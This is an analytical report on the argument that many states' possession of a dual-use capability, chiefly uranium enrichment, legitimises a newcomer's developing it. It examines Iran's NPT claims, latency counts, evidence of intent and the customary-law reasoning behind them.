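# Whether Widespread Adoption of a Dual-Use Capability by Others Justifies Developing It

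## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A dual-use capability is a technology or skill that serves civilian purposes but that its holder can also use to make weapons or cause other serious harm. Uranium enrichment is the standard example, since the same process produces fuel for power stations and material for atomic bombs. The argument from adoption is that developing a dual-use capability is legitimate because many others already have it. Governments that want such a capability often make this argument. AI companies and governments now make it about advanced models, but nuclear policy has the more developed vocabulary for discussing it.

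Iran used the argument in May 2025, during talks with the United States about its nuclear programme. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had claimed on Fox News that only countries with nuclear weapons enrich uranium. Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi answered that "there are several NPT members which enrich uranium while wholly rejecting nuclear weapons", according to AFP's *Iran says 'has every right' to enrich uranium, dismissing US concerns* (2025). The NPT, or nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars every other party from acquiring such weapons. Araghchi was right on the facts. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, pointed to Brazil and Japan, which have enrichment programmes but no nuclear weapons, and to the Netherlands and Germany, which host plants of the URENCO consortium.

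Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that June. In November Araghchi said that Iran was no longer enriching uranium anywhere (AP, *Iran's foreign minister says there is no uranium enrichment*, 2025). Iran has not dropped its claim to a right to enrich. In December 2026 its mission in Vienna denied that the NPT or any other binding instrument sets a 3% ceiling on enrichment, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026).

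### The missing premise

Written out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. Enrichment has civilian uses, and a state can also use it to make bombs.
2. Many states already enrich uranium.
3. Therefore it is legitimate for us to enrich uranium.

The second line is about what states do, the conclusion is about what a state may do, and nothing in the list connects them. For example, nine states have nuclear weapons, but it does not follow that a tenth may build them. A larger number would not help, since a state that has promised by treaty not to acquire the bomb is still bound by that promise even if twenty others have one. Araghchi's sentence avoids this difficulty by appealing only to states that enrich uranium and also reject the bomb, but the argument then depends on what the holders intend as well as on how many there are.

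At least five premises could fill the gap, and people who use the argument seldom say which one they mean:

- Adoption shows that the capability is harmless, or that a newcomer who wants it has innocent intentions.
- Adoption creates a legal right, because what many states do openly and others accept becomes lawful for all.
- Adoption makes refusal unfair, because those who refuse the newcomer allow the same thing to others or keep it for themselves.
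- Adoption makes an admittedly harmful act permissible, because everyone else is doing it too.
- Adoption creates a security need, because a state without the capability is in danger from those that have it.

"Legitimate" has five meanings in this list: safe or well-meant, lawful, fair, morally permissible, and prudent. A government's claim can therefore succeed in one sense and fail in the others. If a state that had enriched peacefully for decades suddenly built a bomb, the evidence for harmlessness would weaken, but any legal right to enrich would remain. A new treaty that banned enrichment but exempted existing plants would end the legal claim and strengthen the complaint about fairness. A reliable promise of protection from an ally could remove the security need without affecting the other four claims.

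These arguments appear in actual disputes. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna makes a legal argument in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), claiming an inalienable right to a full national fuel cycle. The United Kingdom told the same conference that the NPT confers no standalone right to enrich, according to a United Nations transcript. South Korea's case is mostly about fairness. It needs US consent to enrich uranium covered by its cooperation agreement with Washington, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* explains. When Washington appeared willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment, the Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complained of unequal treatment.

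Some of the readings also undermine each other, so combining all five does not necessarily make the case stronger. Levite and Dalton (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment report in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that many South Korean politicians want enrichment for "nuclear latency", by which they explicitly mean the ability to develop nuclear weapons. A government that gives this security reason can hardly also claim that it wants enrichment only for its reactors. Similarly, a speaker who argues that harm is excusable because everyone's doing it has conceded that there is harm.

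### How the same plant serves reactors and bombs

Natural uranium is a mixture of forms, or isotopes. Less than 1% of it is U-235, which splits easily and releases the energy that a reactor or a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's a primer on uranium enrichment, as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) describes the most common method, which is to spin uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the lighter U-235 from the U-238, and to repeat this in stages. Power reactors typically need uranium with up to 5% U-235, research reactors use up to 20%, and weapons grade begins at about 90%.

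Reactor fuel is closer to a bomb than these percentages suggest. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. A plant that removed only U-238 would reach 5% after removing 860 atoms, since 7 is 5% of the remaining 140. It would have to remove another 105 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. Real plants lose some U-235, and the effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, so the true proportions are less extreme. *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, Carlson's paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts 5% fuel at around 70% of the way to weapons grade, and fuel just under 20% at 90%.

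The same machines can enrich uranium for fuel or for bombs. Carlson finds no inherent technical barrier to making highly enriched uranium with any established enrichment technology, and considers centrifuge plants especially easy to adapt. The difference between a fuel plant and a bomb plant is largely how its operators run it and when they stop. Safeguards are therefore important. They are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

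Reprocessing yields plutonium, the other bomb material. While a reactor runs, some of the U-238 in its fuel turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates chemically from the spent fuel. The civilian purposes are to reuse the plutonium as fuel and to deal with spent fuel that does not store well. Weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93% Pu-239, the isotope that bomb designers prefer, while plutonium from a power reactor run normally has about 55%, by Carlson's figures. Operators can get a higher share of Pu-239 by taking the fuel out of the reactor early.

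A state can have nuclear power without either process. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, points out that many countries run reactors without making their own fuel. A government that distrusts foreign suppliers may still want its own fuel plant, but the dispute with Iran is about that kind of plant, not nuclear electricity itself.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

States that could build a nuclear bomb but have not done so can be in quite different positions, and writers use the terms for these positions loosely. Levite and Dalton try to define them precisely. They use latency to mean the unintended build-up of weapons-relevant capabilities, through peaceful nuclear or other military programmes, by a state with no plan for a weapons option. A state that is hedging deliberately develops what it would need for a bomb but holds back for the time being. A threshold state has gone furthest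 in this direction and could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to.

They place these positions on a continuum that ends with a finished weapon. All the times are rough estimates.

| Status | Time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Over 2 years | General technical capacity, with no orientation towards weapons |
| Hedging | Over 6 months | A reversible option that it created on purpose |
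| Threshold | About 3 to 6 months | A programme for bomb material, basic weapon design and delivery options |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate components for a crude first weapon, and improvised delivery |
| Weapons almost ready for delivery | Hours to days | Bomb cores and explosive packages, kept apart from each other and from the delivery vehicles |
| Deliverable weapons | Ready | Assembled warheads on missiles or other delivery vehicles |

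In Levite and Dalton's scheme, capability and intent increase together from the first row of the table to the last, but Japan doesn't fit this pattern. They write that it has had many of the technical capabilities for nuclear weapons since the 1970s and could probably build them within months, which puts it close to the threshold in terms of time. Yet they see little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option, so its intent puts it near the first row. This matters because Iranian officials like to cite Japan as a state that holds the capability. An Iranian diplomat, quoted by Arab News, compared Iran's position under the 2015 nuclear deal to a model "that Japan and some others have". Two states can have similar equipment for different purposes, and the equipment is much easier to inspect than the purpose.

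Levite and Dalton compare latency to the lower slopes of a mountain, where people out for a walk mix with climbers bound for the summit. Stated intentions are of limited help in telling the two groups apart. L'Orient Today's *Iran says not seeking nuclear weapon or relinquishing enrichment rights* reported that in June 2026 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, offered to state in writing that his country had no intention of building a bomb, but refused to give up enrichment. Both a state with purely civilian aims and one that was hedging could sign that statement.

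Carlson uses "latency" more widely, for any state whose peaceful programme has given it capabilities that it could use to produce nuclear weapons, whether by accident or by design. This report follows him, using "latency" or "latent capability" to mean having the technical means to build a weapon without having built one, whatever the intention. The narrow definition implies that a latent state's intentions are innocent, so anyone using it to list latent states would be assuming what the argument from adoption has to prove. "Hedging" still implies a deliberate choice. "Threshold status" means being able to build a first weapon within a short time of deciding to. Levite and Dalton also require that the state meant to reach that point, but intent is better treated as a separate question, as Japan illustrates.

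Breakout time is how long a holder would need to go from its present capability to a weapon, or to the material for one. Analysts usually measure the time to the material, because its production is relatively easy to observe and count. The IAEA's conservative estimate of the material needed for a first-generation weapon is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. But Levite and Dalton think a threshold state needs four things besides material: the ability to design and build a warhead, the ability to deliver it, the ability to operate it as a military force, and a strategy for holding the option open. Insiders can misjudge all of this as badly as outsiders. For example, Iraqi scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein a pace of progress that was technically impossible.

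Carlson calculated that under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed 12 months to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. Iranian spokesmen had talked of eventually building a plant with a capacity of a million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, which could cut that time to as little as two days. Even that plant would be small by commercial standards. Carlson reports a general view in the industry that enrichment pays only when it supplies at least 20 reactors, which takes around three million units a year. A civilian plant large enough to make economic sense would therefore leave other states almost no warning, and it would be hard to justify the cost of a plant small enough to give them time.

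### Developing, possessing, deploying and using

The argument from adoption also tends to merge four acts, which are developing, possessing, deploying and using a capability. Developing a capability means acquiring the technology and the skill, for instance by building centrifuges and learning to run them. Possessing it means having the result available. Deploying a nuclear weapon requires a delivery vehicle, trained forces and a command system. Using it, in the plain sense, means detonating it.

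States have paused for years between these acts. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but, according to Levite and Dalton, probably did not begin to manufacture weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. Pakistan reportedly began making weapons in the early 1990s but kept the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart. The acts can also happen in a different order. Levite and Dalton define a threshold strategy as including the aim of exploiting threshold status politically, for purposes such as coercion or deterrence, so a state can get some of the use of a bomb before it has one.

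Iran's defenders themselves distinguish enrichment from weaponisation. *The nuclear pretext and the politics of perpetual pressure*, a Tehran Times opinion piece from November 2026, begins with "Enrichment is not weaponisation", then lists making weapons-grade material, engineering a device and fitting it to a delivery system as separate stages. The distinction is correct and a good reply to anyone who treats a centrifuge as proof of a bomb. It also limits how Iran can use other states as precedents, because a state that enriches and goes no further is a precedent only for enriching.

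Even "enriching" may be too broad a description. When Araghchi made the comparison in May 2025, Iran was enriching to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that no other country without nuclear weapons enriches to such levels. Japan and Brazil are precedents for having an enrichment programme, but not for enriching to 60%.

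## How many states hold the capability, and what the number shows

Published estimates of how many states could build a nuclear weapon differ by a factor of more than ten. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) surveyed earlier counts in *Almost nuclear*. The highest implied that any country with a civil nuclear programme qualified, which could mean 69 states. Under the strictest, states without nuclear weapons qualified only if they produced fuel on a large scale, and only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands did. Most of the gap comes from what each author chose to count, so the claim that many other states have the capability means little unless the speaker defines the capability.

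### The "35 to 40 countries"

The most quoted figure goes back to Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA from 1997 to 2009. In September 2004 he told the agency's General Conference that, by some estimates, 40 or more countries knew how to produce nuclear weapons. He added the condition "if they have the required fissile material", meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), traced how others restated that sentence. A US National Defense University study reported that as many as 35 or 40 nations were now thought to know how to acquire nuclear weapons. Austria's government changed "know-how" to "technical capability" in a statement to an NPT meeting in 2007. Greenpeace, citing ElBaradei, wrote that 35–40 countries had "the capability of building atomic weapons in several months". This version omitted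 his condition about material and added a time frame he never mentioned. Similarly, when ElBaradei spoke in 2006 of the need to avoid a future in which another 20 or 30 states could develop weapons very quickly, several writers reported this as a count of states that already could.

Sagan also criticises academic counts that reached similar totals. In 1984 Stephen Meyer scored countries on technical and economic indicators such as steel production, electricity capacity and nitric acid. Because he could not measure weapons expertise directly, he counted three years of running a research reactor as evidence of nuclear engineers, and a car industry (or car assembly plus radio and television manufacture) as evidence of specialists in explosives and electronics. He found that 34 states were capable in 1982. Richard Stoll later dropped the requirement for domestic uranium, assuming any state could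 buy it, and reached 48 for 1992. In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published a version with seven indicators.

Some of the results are absurd. Jo and Gartzke's data give Trinidad and Tobago a higher degree of nuclear latency in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. South Africa fell short of full capability, although it had built six bombs in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela received the top score although they had no means of making bomb material.

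Sagan argues that these indicators measure self-sufficiency, or how far a state could sustain a long weapons programme without outside help. Latency is how quickly a state could get a weapon from where it stands now. A state can rank high on one and low on the other, and self-sufficiency may not matter much in practice, since every state that has built the bomb had some help from others.

He doubts that any single measure of latency could work. States with the same equipment would take different amounts of time to build a weapon, and estimates also depend on what counts as a finished one. Outside observers often say that Japan would need six months to a year. An internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years, because it assumed a warhead small enough to fit on a missile.

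The figure of 40 is little use as a precedent for a government that wants to enrich uranium, because a country can have physicists who understand how a bomb works without enriching uranium itself.

### Counting plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach followed Sagan's advice and counted enrichment and reprocessing plants, because getting the fissile material is the hardest step in making a bomb. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, reasoning that a state without one was very unlikely to attempt either process. They searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources on each country. They included a plant only if they had at least two independent sources for it. To rule a country out, they wanted at least five sources indicating that it had never pursued such a plant, and 38 countries met that standard. The other 31 had at least one plant at some time between 1939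 and 2012.

The article counted 241 plants, and the later version that Fuhrmann (2016) released as the *Nuclear Latency Dataset* has 253. For each plant the dataset records:

- when construction began and when the plant operated
- the process, and the size (laboratory, pilot or commercial)
- whether the plant had a military purpose, and whether the state began it in secret
- whether it was under safeguards, had foreign help or had owners in several countries.

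The dataset's threshold for inclusion is low. A plant counts once construction starts, even if it never works, and a single laboratory puts a country on the list. About 40% of the plants were laboratories. Six of the 31 states, including Algeria and Romania, built only one plant, while the United States and Russia each built more than a dozen. The total is also cumulative over seven decades. In the peak year, 1987, 22 countries were operating plants.

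Herzog (2020), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"*, objects to this yes-or-no coding because having a facility does not prove that a state has mastered the technology. Iraq and Libya are among the 31, and both tried and failed to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that some readers will find their threshold low, and they recorded plant sizes so that others could set a higher one. Fuhrmann set a higher one himself in a 2024 book. According to a review by Lodgaard, of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, the book separates states that could make only laboratory quantities of material from those that could make enough for at least one bomb. Thirteen states stopped at the first level, ten stopped at the second, and another ten acquired weapons.

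Most of these counts include states with nuclear weapons, but a government that wants to show that enrichment is compatible with having no weapons needs examples of states without them. In 2015, Carlson listed ten states without nuclear weapons that had demonstrated enrichment or reprocessing. Eight had demonstrated enrichment (Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands and South Africa) and four had demonstrated reprocessing (Belgium, Germany, Italy and Japan), with Germany and Japan on both lists. "Demonstrated" includes states that have since stopped, and South Africa is an awkward precedent for restraint because it built bombs before giving them up.

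Fewer states currently enrich uranium. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary by Alvin Chew for RSIS, a Singapore research school, names five without nuclear weapons that do: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Iran was a sixth until the attacks of June 2025. Of these six, only Iran enriched to 60%, according to Grossi. The level matters because 20% is generally considered the lowest enrichment practicable for a weapon, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

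| What is counted | States | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Has built a research reactor | 69 | 1939–2012 |
| Has the industrial base for a weapons programme (Stoll) | 48 | 1992 |
| Has the know-how, if it could get the material (ElBaradei) | 40 or more | 2004 |
| Has built or begun an enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size | 31 | 1939–2012 |
| Has demonstrated either process and has no nuclear weapons | 10 | 2015 |
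| Enriches uranium and has no nuclear weapons | 5 | January 2026 |
| Enriches uranium to 60% and has no nuclear weapons | 1 (Iran) | May 2025 |

The claim that others have the capability is true in every row except the last, but the relevant row is the one describing what the newcomer proposes to do. A state planning a small, inspected plant for 5% fuel can point to five current examples.

### Does the record of other states show innocence?

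A newcomer that has chosen the right row may argue that its own plant is no sign that it wants a bomb, since other holders have not built one.

Fuhrmann and Tkach's data allow a rough test. Ten of their 31 states (32%) went on to acquire nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa. All ten belong in the set because each made its own bomb material. The count excludes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited the Soviet weapons left on their territory after 1991 and sent them back to Russia. The other 21 states (68%) did not acquire a bomb.

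This supports the newcomer up to a point. If two thirds of the states with such a plant never built a bomb, having the plant doesn't prove that a state will build one. A 1977 forecast also supports the newcomer. In it, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues named nine states without nuclear weapons that had access to bomb material and could, they thought, produce a weapon within a year. Sagan lists them as Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Of these, only South Africa built a weapon. North Korea, which has since built an arsenal, was in the group that Wohlstetter's team placed furthest from a bomb, at six years or more.

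Herzog cites research finding that nuclear energy programmes do not often lead to weapons and may even encourage restraint. These programmes attract international scrutiny, and a government that sought nuclear weapons would risk losing access to foreign nuclear suppliers.

Some states that never built a bomb may still have wanted one. By Fuhrmann and Tkach's coding, 22 of the 31 states (71%) had at least one plant with a military purpose. These must include all ten that acquired weapons, so 12 of the 21 that never did also had a military plant. The definition is broad because it counts any plant that the armed forces helped to build or run. But it leaves out states that may have wanted a civilian plant partly to keep a weapons option open.

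Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, use a slightly different list of 32 latent states and get an even less reassuring result. Ten acquired weapons, and 17 others had a weapons programme at some time. Only Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain never had one. These figures cover each state's whole history, so they don't measure present intentions. Japan, for example, is not among those five, although Whitlark and Mehta describe its current aims as purely civilian. In their statistical analysis, they also found that security concerns lead states to acquire these plants much more than energy needs do.

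Even a state with no weapons programme may value the option of building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) quotes a secret 1978 document in which Brazil's National Security Council said that nuclear latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. It also cites a 1987 report in the newspaper El País that Spanish officials saw their own capacity as a powerful deterrent to countries in North Africa. Spain is one of Whitlark and Mehta's five states with a clean record. In 1977, a Yugoslav general publicly warned that an attack on his country would lead it to build nuclear weapons (Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*). Yugoslavia had one small reprocessing facility at the time.

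### Why neither percentage carries over to a newcomer

Most states with the capability never built a bomb, though a third did. Either figure would be a poor forecast for the next state to build a plant, because both average over states that differ in ways that affect the outcome.

The share depends partly on the dates covered. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states had all tested bombs before 1967, and they sought the bomb from the start, before they had full civilian programmes. Excluding them lowers the share to 5 out of 26, or 19%. Nuclear weapons activities also became less common after the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Herzog reports a count by Müller and Schmidt in which 24 of 58 economically capable states (41%) engaged in such activities before that date, and 13 of 83 (16%) did so afterwards.

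Carlson notes that South Korea and Japan depend on the United States to meet the threat from North Korea. Such an alliance reduces the motive to build a bomb, and also the opportunity, because the ally is watching. Germany and the Netherlands are also US allies, so three of the five states on Chew's list have this protection. Their restraint is weak evidence about what a state without a powerful ally would do.

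Region matters for similar reasons. Of the six states found in breach of their safeguards agreements by 2015, Carlson associates four with the Middle East: Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Dutch and Iranian plants could contain identical centrifuges, but the Netherlands does not expect to fight a neighbour.

Inspection also expanded over the period. Few enrichment and reprocessing plants were under safeguards between 1970 and 1990, but about half were by the end of 2012. Brazil and Argentina also have a joint agency that checks nuclear material in both countries. Inspections may be part of the reason a closely inspected state builds no bomb, so a newcomer can cite such states as a precedent only if it accepts the same inspections.

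The states that hold the capability are not a random sample. More than half of the countries with research reactors never pursued enrichment or reprocessing, so those that did had some particular reason to. Carlson describes the established enrichment companies as very careful about whom they supply, and they supply plants only as sealed "black boxes" that the customer cannot copy. Today's peaceful holders are therefore partly the states that suppliers already trusted, a group that does not include a state that has to develop the technology against suppliers' opposition.

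Herzog suggests that states pass through a "danger zone" while they are developing a nuclear industry. Before it, they lack the means to build a bomb, and those that leave it without one have already passed up many chances to build it. His evidence is preliminary, but if he is right, the restraint of a state with a mature nuclear industry, such as Japan, is the weakest evidence about the states most likely to cite it, because they are only now entering the zone.

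Some of these differences can favour a newcomer. South Korea has a US alliance, and in 2015 Carlson saw no serious suggestion that its intentions were anything but peaceful. But it also faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, and some of its politicians openly want a weapons option. A percentage for all latent states since 1939 cannot be used to weigh those facts against each other.

### Evidence about the state itself

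Carlson offers a way to judge a programme by what the state does. He separates capability from motivation. Capability covers bomb material, the work of turning it into a weapon, and a delivery system, usually a ballistic missile. To assess motivation he looks at whether the state is in a region of tension, feels under threat or is in confrontation with others, and whether it has allies. He argues that both can be assessed from facts, and lists nine warning signs:

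- an enrichment or reprocessing programme out of proportion to the state's nuclear power programme
- stockpiles of enriched uranium or plutonium beyond civilian needs
- illicit purchases of nuclear material, equipment or technology
- types of plant, or ways of running one, that would help in making weapons, such as removing fuel from a power reactor unusually early
- safeguards violations or poor cooperation with the IAEA
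- apparent work on weapon design or components
- development of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead
- a location or strategic situation that gives the state a motive
- military involvement in a supposedly civilian programme.

Carlson argues that any one of these could be a warning and that a combination would be grounds for serious concern. In 2015 he judged that Iran would fail every criterion.

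Several of the signs also appear in states that few people suspect. Argentina and Brazil have only a handful of reactors between them, far fewer than the 20 that would make an enrichment plant economic. In 2015 both were refusing the additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Carlson thinks no state with nothing to hide has a convincing reason to reject it. A sign is informative only if it is more common among states that want a weapons option than among states that do not. The absence of a sign may also mean little, since some of this activity is hard to detect. Carlson warns that the only visible sign of hedging may be an enrichment programme with no clear civilian justification.

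Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to combine facts about one state with the record of others. Suppose 100 states have just started to enrich uranium, and 32 of them are enriching it at least partly for weapons, a figure taken from the share of latent states that acquired the bomb. Suppose also that 60% of those 32 states have an undeclared nuclear site, compared with 10% of the states whose aims are purely civilian. These two percentages are invented for illustration.

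Of the 100 states, about 19 of the 32 that want weapons will then have an undeclared site, as will about 7 of the 68 that don't, for a total of about 26. If inspectors find such a site in one of the 100 states, the probability that that state wants weapons rises from 32% to about 74%.

The state may also have no civilian need for its own enriched uranium. If this is twice as common among states that want weapons as among those that don't, the odds double from about 19 to 7 to about 38 to 7, and the probability reaches 85%. This assumes that the two facts are independent among states with the same aims, which may not be true. If states with secret sites usually lack reactors as well, the second fact adds little evidence and 85% is too high.

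The starting figure is disputable, so the table repeats the calculation with two others from the sources above. Neither is ideal, because the lower one covers economically capable states in general, most of which never enriched uranium, and the higher one includes the states that built bombs before the NPT existed.

| Starting figure taken from | Start | No undeclared site | Undeclared site | Undeclared site and no civilian need |
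|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable states with weapons activities after 1968 (13 of 83) | 16% | 8% | 53% | 69% |
| Latent states that acquired weapons (10 of 31) | 32% | 17% | 74% | 85% |
| Latent states with a military plant (22 of 31) | 71% | 52% | 94% | 97% |

The record of other states affects this calculation only through the starting figure. That figure matters, as the difference between the top and bottom rows shows, but on these assumptions an undeclared site makes a weapons aim more likely than not even from the lowest start. A government that has hidden a plant therefore cannot offset this evidence by naming more states that enrich openly. The same reasoning can also help a newcomer, because giving inspectors enough access to establish that there is no secret site lowers the estimate in every row.

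Fuhrmann and Tkach's data suggest that secrecy is informative about a state's aims, but less so about whether it acquires weapons. Twenty-one of their 31 states built at least one plant in secret, and all 21 arguably had dedicated weapons programmes, though analysts may think so partly because of the secrecy. Only ten of the 31 acquired weapons, so at least 11 states built a secret plant and never got a bomb.

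Any such estimate also describes only the present, and a plant can outlast the government that built it. ElBaradei made this point in the 2004 speech, warning that good intentions depend on a country's sense of security and could change rapidly. Sagan thinks the capability may itself contribute to the change, because officials who favour a bomb can argue that it would now be easy to build, and a leader who wants one could build it during a short time in office.

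### How the United States has responded to open and secret plants

Governments have to act on this kind of evidence, and some research examines how the United States has done so. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) asked in *Atomic Ambiguity* whether a state that acquires enrichment or reprocessing receives more or fewer cooperative overtures from the United States. Earlier studies had mostly looked at conflict, and had used broad measures of state behaviour. Mattiacci and colleagues used event data, which record individual interactions between governments, and distinguished plants by size and by whether the state had kept them secret.

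States with overt laboratory-scale plants received significantly more cooperative overtures from Washington. States that had made a concerted effort to hide their plants received fewer, whether those plants were laboratories or larger pilot plants.

Whitlark and Mehta suggest that the United States may cooperate with states that could one day want a bomb to win them over and gain leverage over them later, rather than to reward innocence. They cite Japan, which received substantial US military and economic assistance after 1972 while running an open civilian programme. On that explanation, cooperation is partly a response to worry about what the state might do. The finding is also a correlation, and some of it could arise because friends of the United States had less reason to hide their plants.

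## Whether common practice creates a legal right

Five states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium openly and under inspection, and no court or international body has ruled that they act unlawfully. Governments that want the same technology often treat this as proof of a legal right. State practice can become customary law or guide how a treaty is interpreted, but both require more than showing that several states do the same thing.

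### Custom and later practice

Custom is law that arises from states' conduct rather than from a written agreement. The statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". A claimant therefore has to show that states generally behave in a certain way and believe the law entitles or obliges them to. For example, governments nearly always roll out a red carpet for a visiting president, but this isn't a customary rule because none of them thinks the law requires it. Immunity from arrest is a customary rule, since governments refrain from arresting visiting presidents and regard that as a legal duty.

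A 1969 case shows that counting precedents is not enough to establish a customary rule. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the North Sea bed with West Germany along a line equally distant from their coasts. The Court heard of some fifteen boundaries that other states had drawn by that method, but it found no customary rule requiring it. More than half of those states had joined, or soon joined, a treaty containing the method, so they were presumably applying the treaty. There was no evidence that the others had felt legally obliged to use it. The five enriching states are in a similar position, because all of them belong to the NPT and run their plants under its safeguards. Their conduct is evidence of what the NPT allows, but it is poor evidence of a right outside the treaty.

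Conduct can also help to interpret a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take into account later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the 2000 NPT review conference, relies on this rule in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, published in Arms Control Today. Practice by five of the NPT's 191 parties counts only if the rest accept it as a correct reading of the treaty. Their silence is some evidence that they do, at least where they had reason to object.

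A state may be free to enrich uranium in the sense that no rule forbids it. It may also have a stronger right, which obliges others not to stop it or even to sell it the equipment. A shopper is free in the first sense to buy the last loaf in a bakery, but another customer who buys it first does him no wrong. Japan has enriched uranium for decades without interference. Other states may have had a duty to leave Japan alone, or they may have had no such duty and seen no reason to interfere, so the practice of enriching proves at most that no rule forbids it.

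A state doesn't usually need to show that others have a capability before it can lawfully develop it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which concerned a collision between ships, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, took the same approach to weapons in 1986, finding that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted it, by treaty or otherwise. On this principle, the first state to build a centrifuge was as free to do so as the tenth. A state that has accepted a limit must keep to it, however many others have not accepted it. Other states' practice is useful mainly when an opponent claims that a treaty's general wording bans the capability, because decades of open enrichment without protest are good evidence against that reading.

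### What Articles II, III and IV require

Under Article II of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive them, "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, or accept help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It adds that safeguards should not hamper economic development or international cooperation.

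Iran relies on Article IV. Its first paragraph provides that nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for "peaceful purposes". The right applies "without discrimination", but states must exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II. Article I forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from passing on weapons or helping others make them. In the second paragraph of Article IV, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

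None of these articles mentions enrichment or reprocessing. Article IV also omits Article III from its conditions, so one can argue that a safeguards violation does not affect the right. The parties partly addressed this in 1995, when they made the treaty permanent and adopted principles describing the right as subject to Articles I, II and III. Lawyers disagree about whether such conference decisions have legal force.

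### The claim to the whole fuel cycle

The legal scholar Daniel Joyner makes the broadest claim, in Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right*. He argues from the *Lotus* principle that a state may have a national fuel cycle because no rule of international law prohibits one, provided that the state builds no bomb and concludes a safeguards agreement. He reads Article IV as recognising this right, not creating it. He thinks recognition by more than 190 states strongly suggests that the right is a fundamental one, which other states and international organisations have a duty to respect. He considers that duty a peremptory norm, the highest rank of rule in international law, which no treaty can override. He concludes that the UN Security Council had no power in 2006 to order Iran to stop enriching, and that the order was void.

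Several governments accept at least the first part of this argument. At the 2026 review conference, Russian delegate Mikhail Kondratenkov said that the treaty does not limit the fuel cycle or the quantity or enrichment level of material, as long as the material stays under safeguards and out of weapons (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). Iran's mission to the UN took the same position on enrichment levels (Gokmen, 2026, *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). Supporters can also cite the 2010 review conference, where the parties agreed by consensus to respect each country's fuel-cycle policies.

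The argument is weak where it infers a duty on others from a state's freedom to enrich uranium. Under the *Lotus* principle, a state does nothing unlawful by enriching, but that does not oblige other states, still less the Security Council, to tolerate it. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty all recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but they have disagreed since the 1960s about whether it covers making fuel, so the number of parties cannot settle that question.

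The claim to peremptory rank is even harder to defend. Any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, yet states regularly bargain over enrichment. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates bound itself not to enrich or reprocess. Iran accepted a 3.67% ceiling on enrichment for 15 years in the 2015 nuclear deal. Joyner could reply that a state can keep a right while choosing not to exercise it. But if consent matters, then by joining the UN Iran also consented to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

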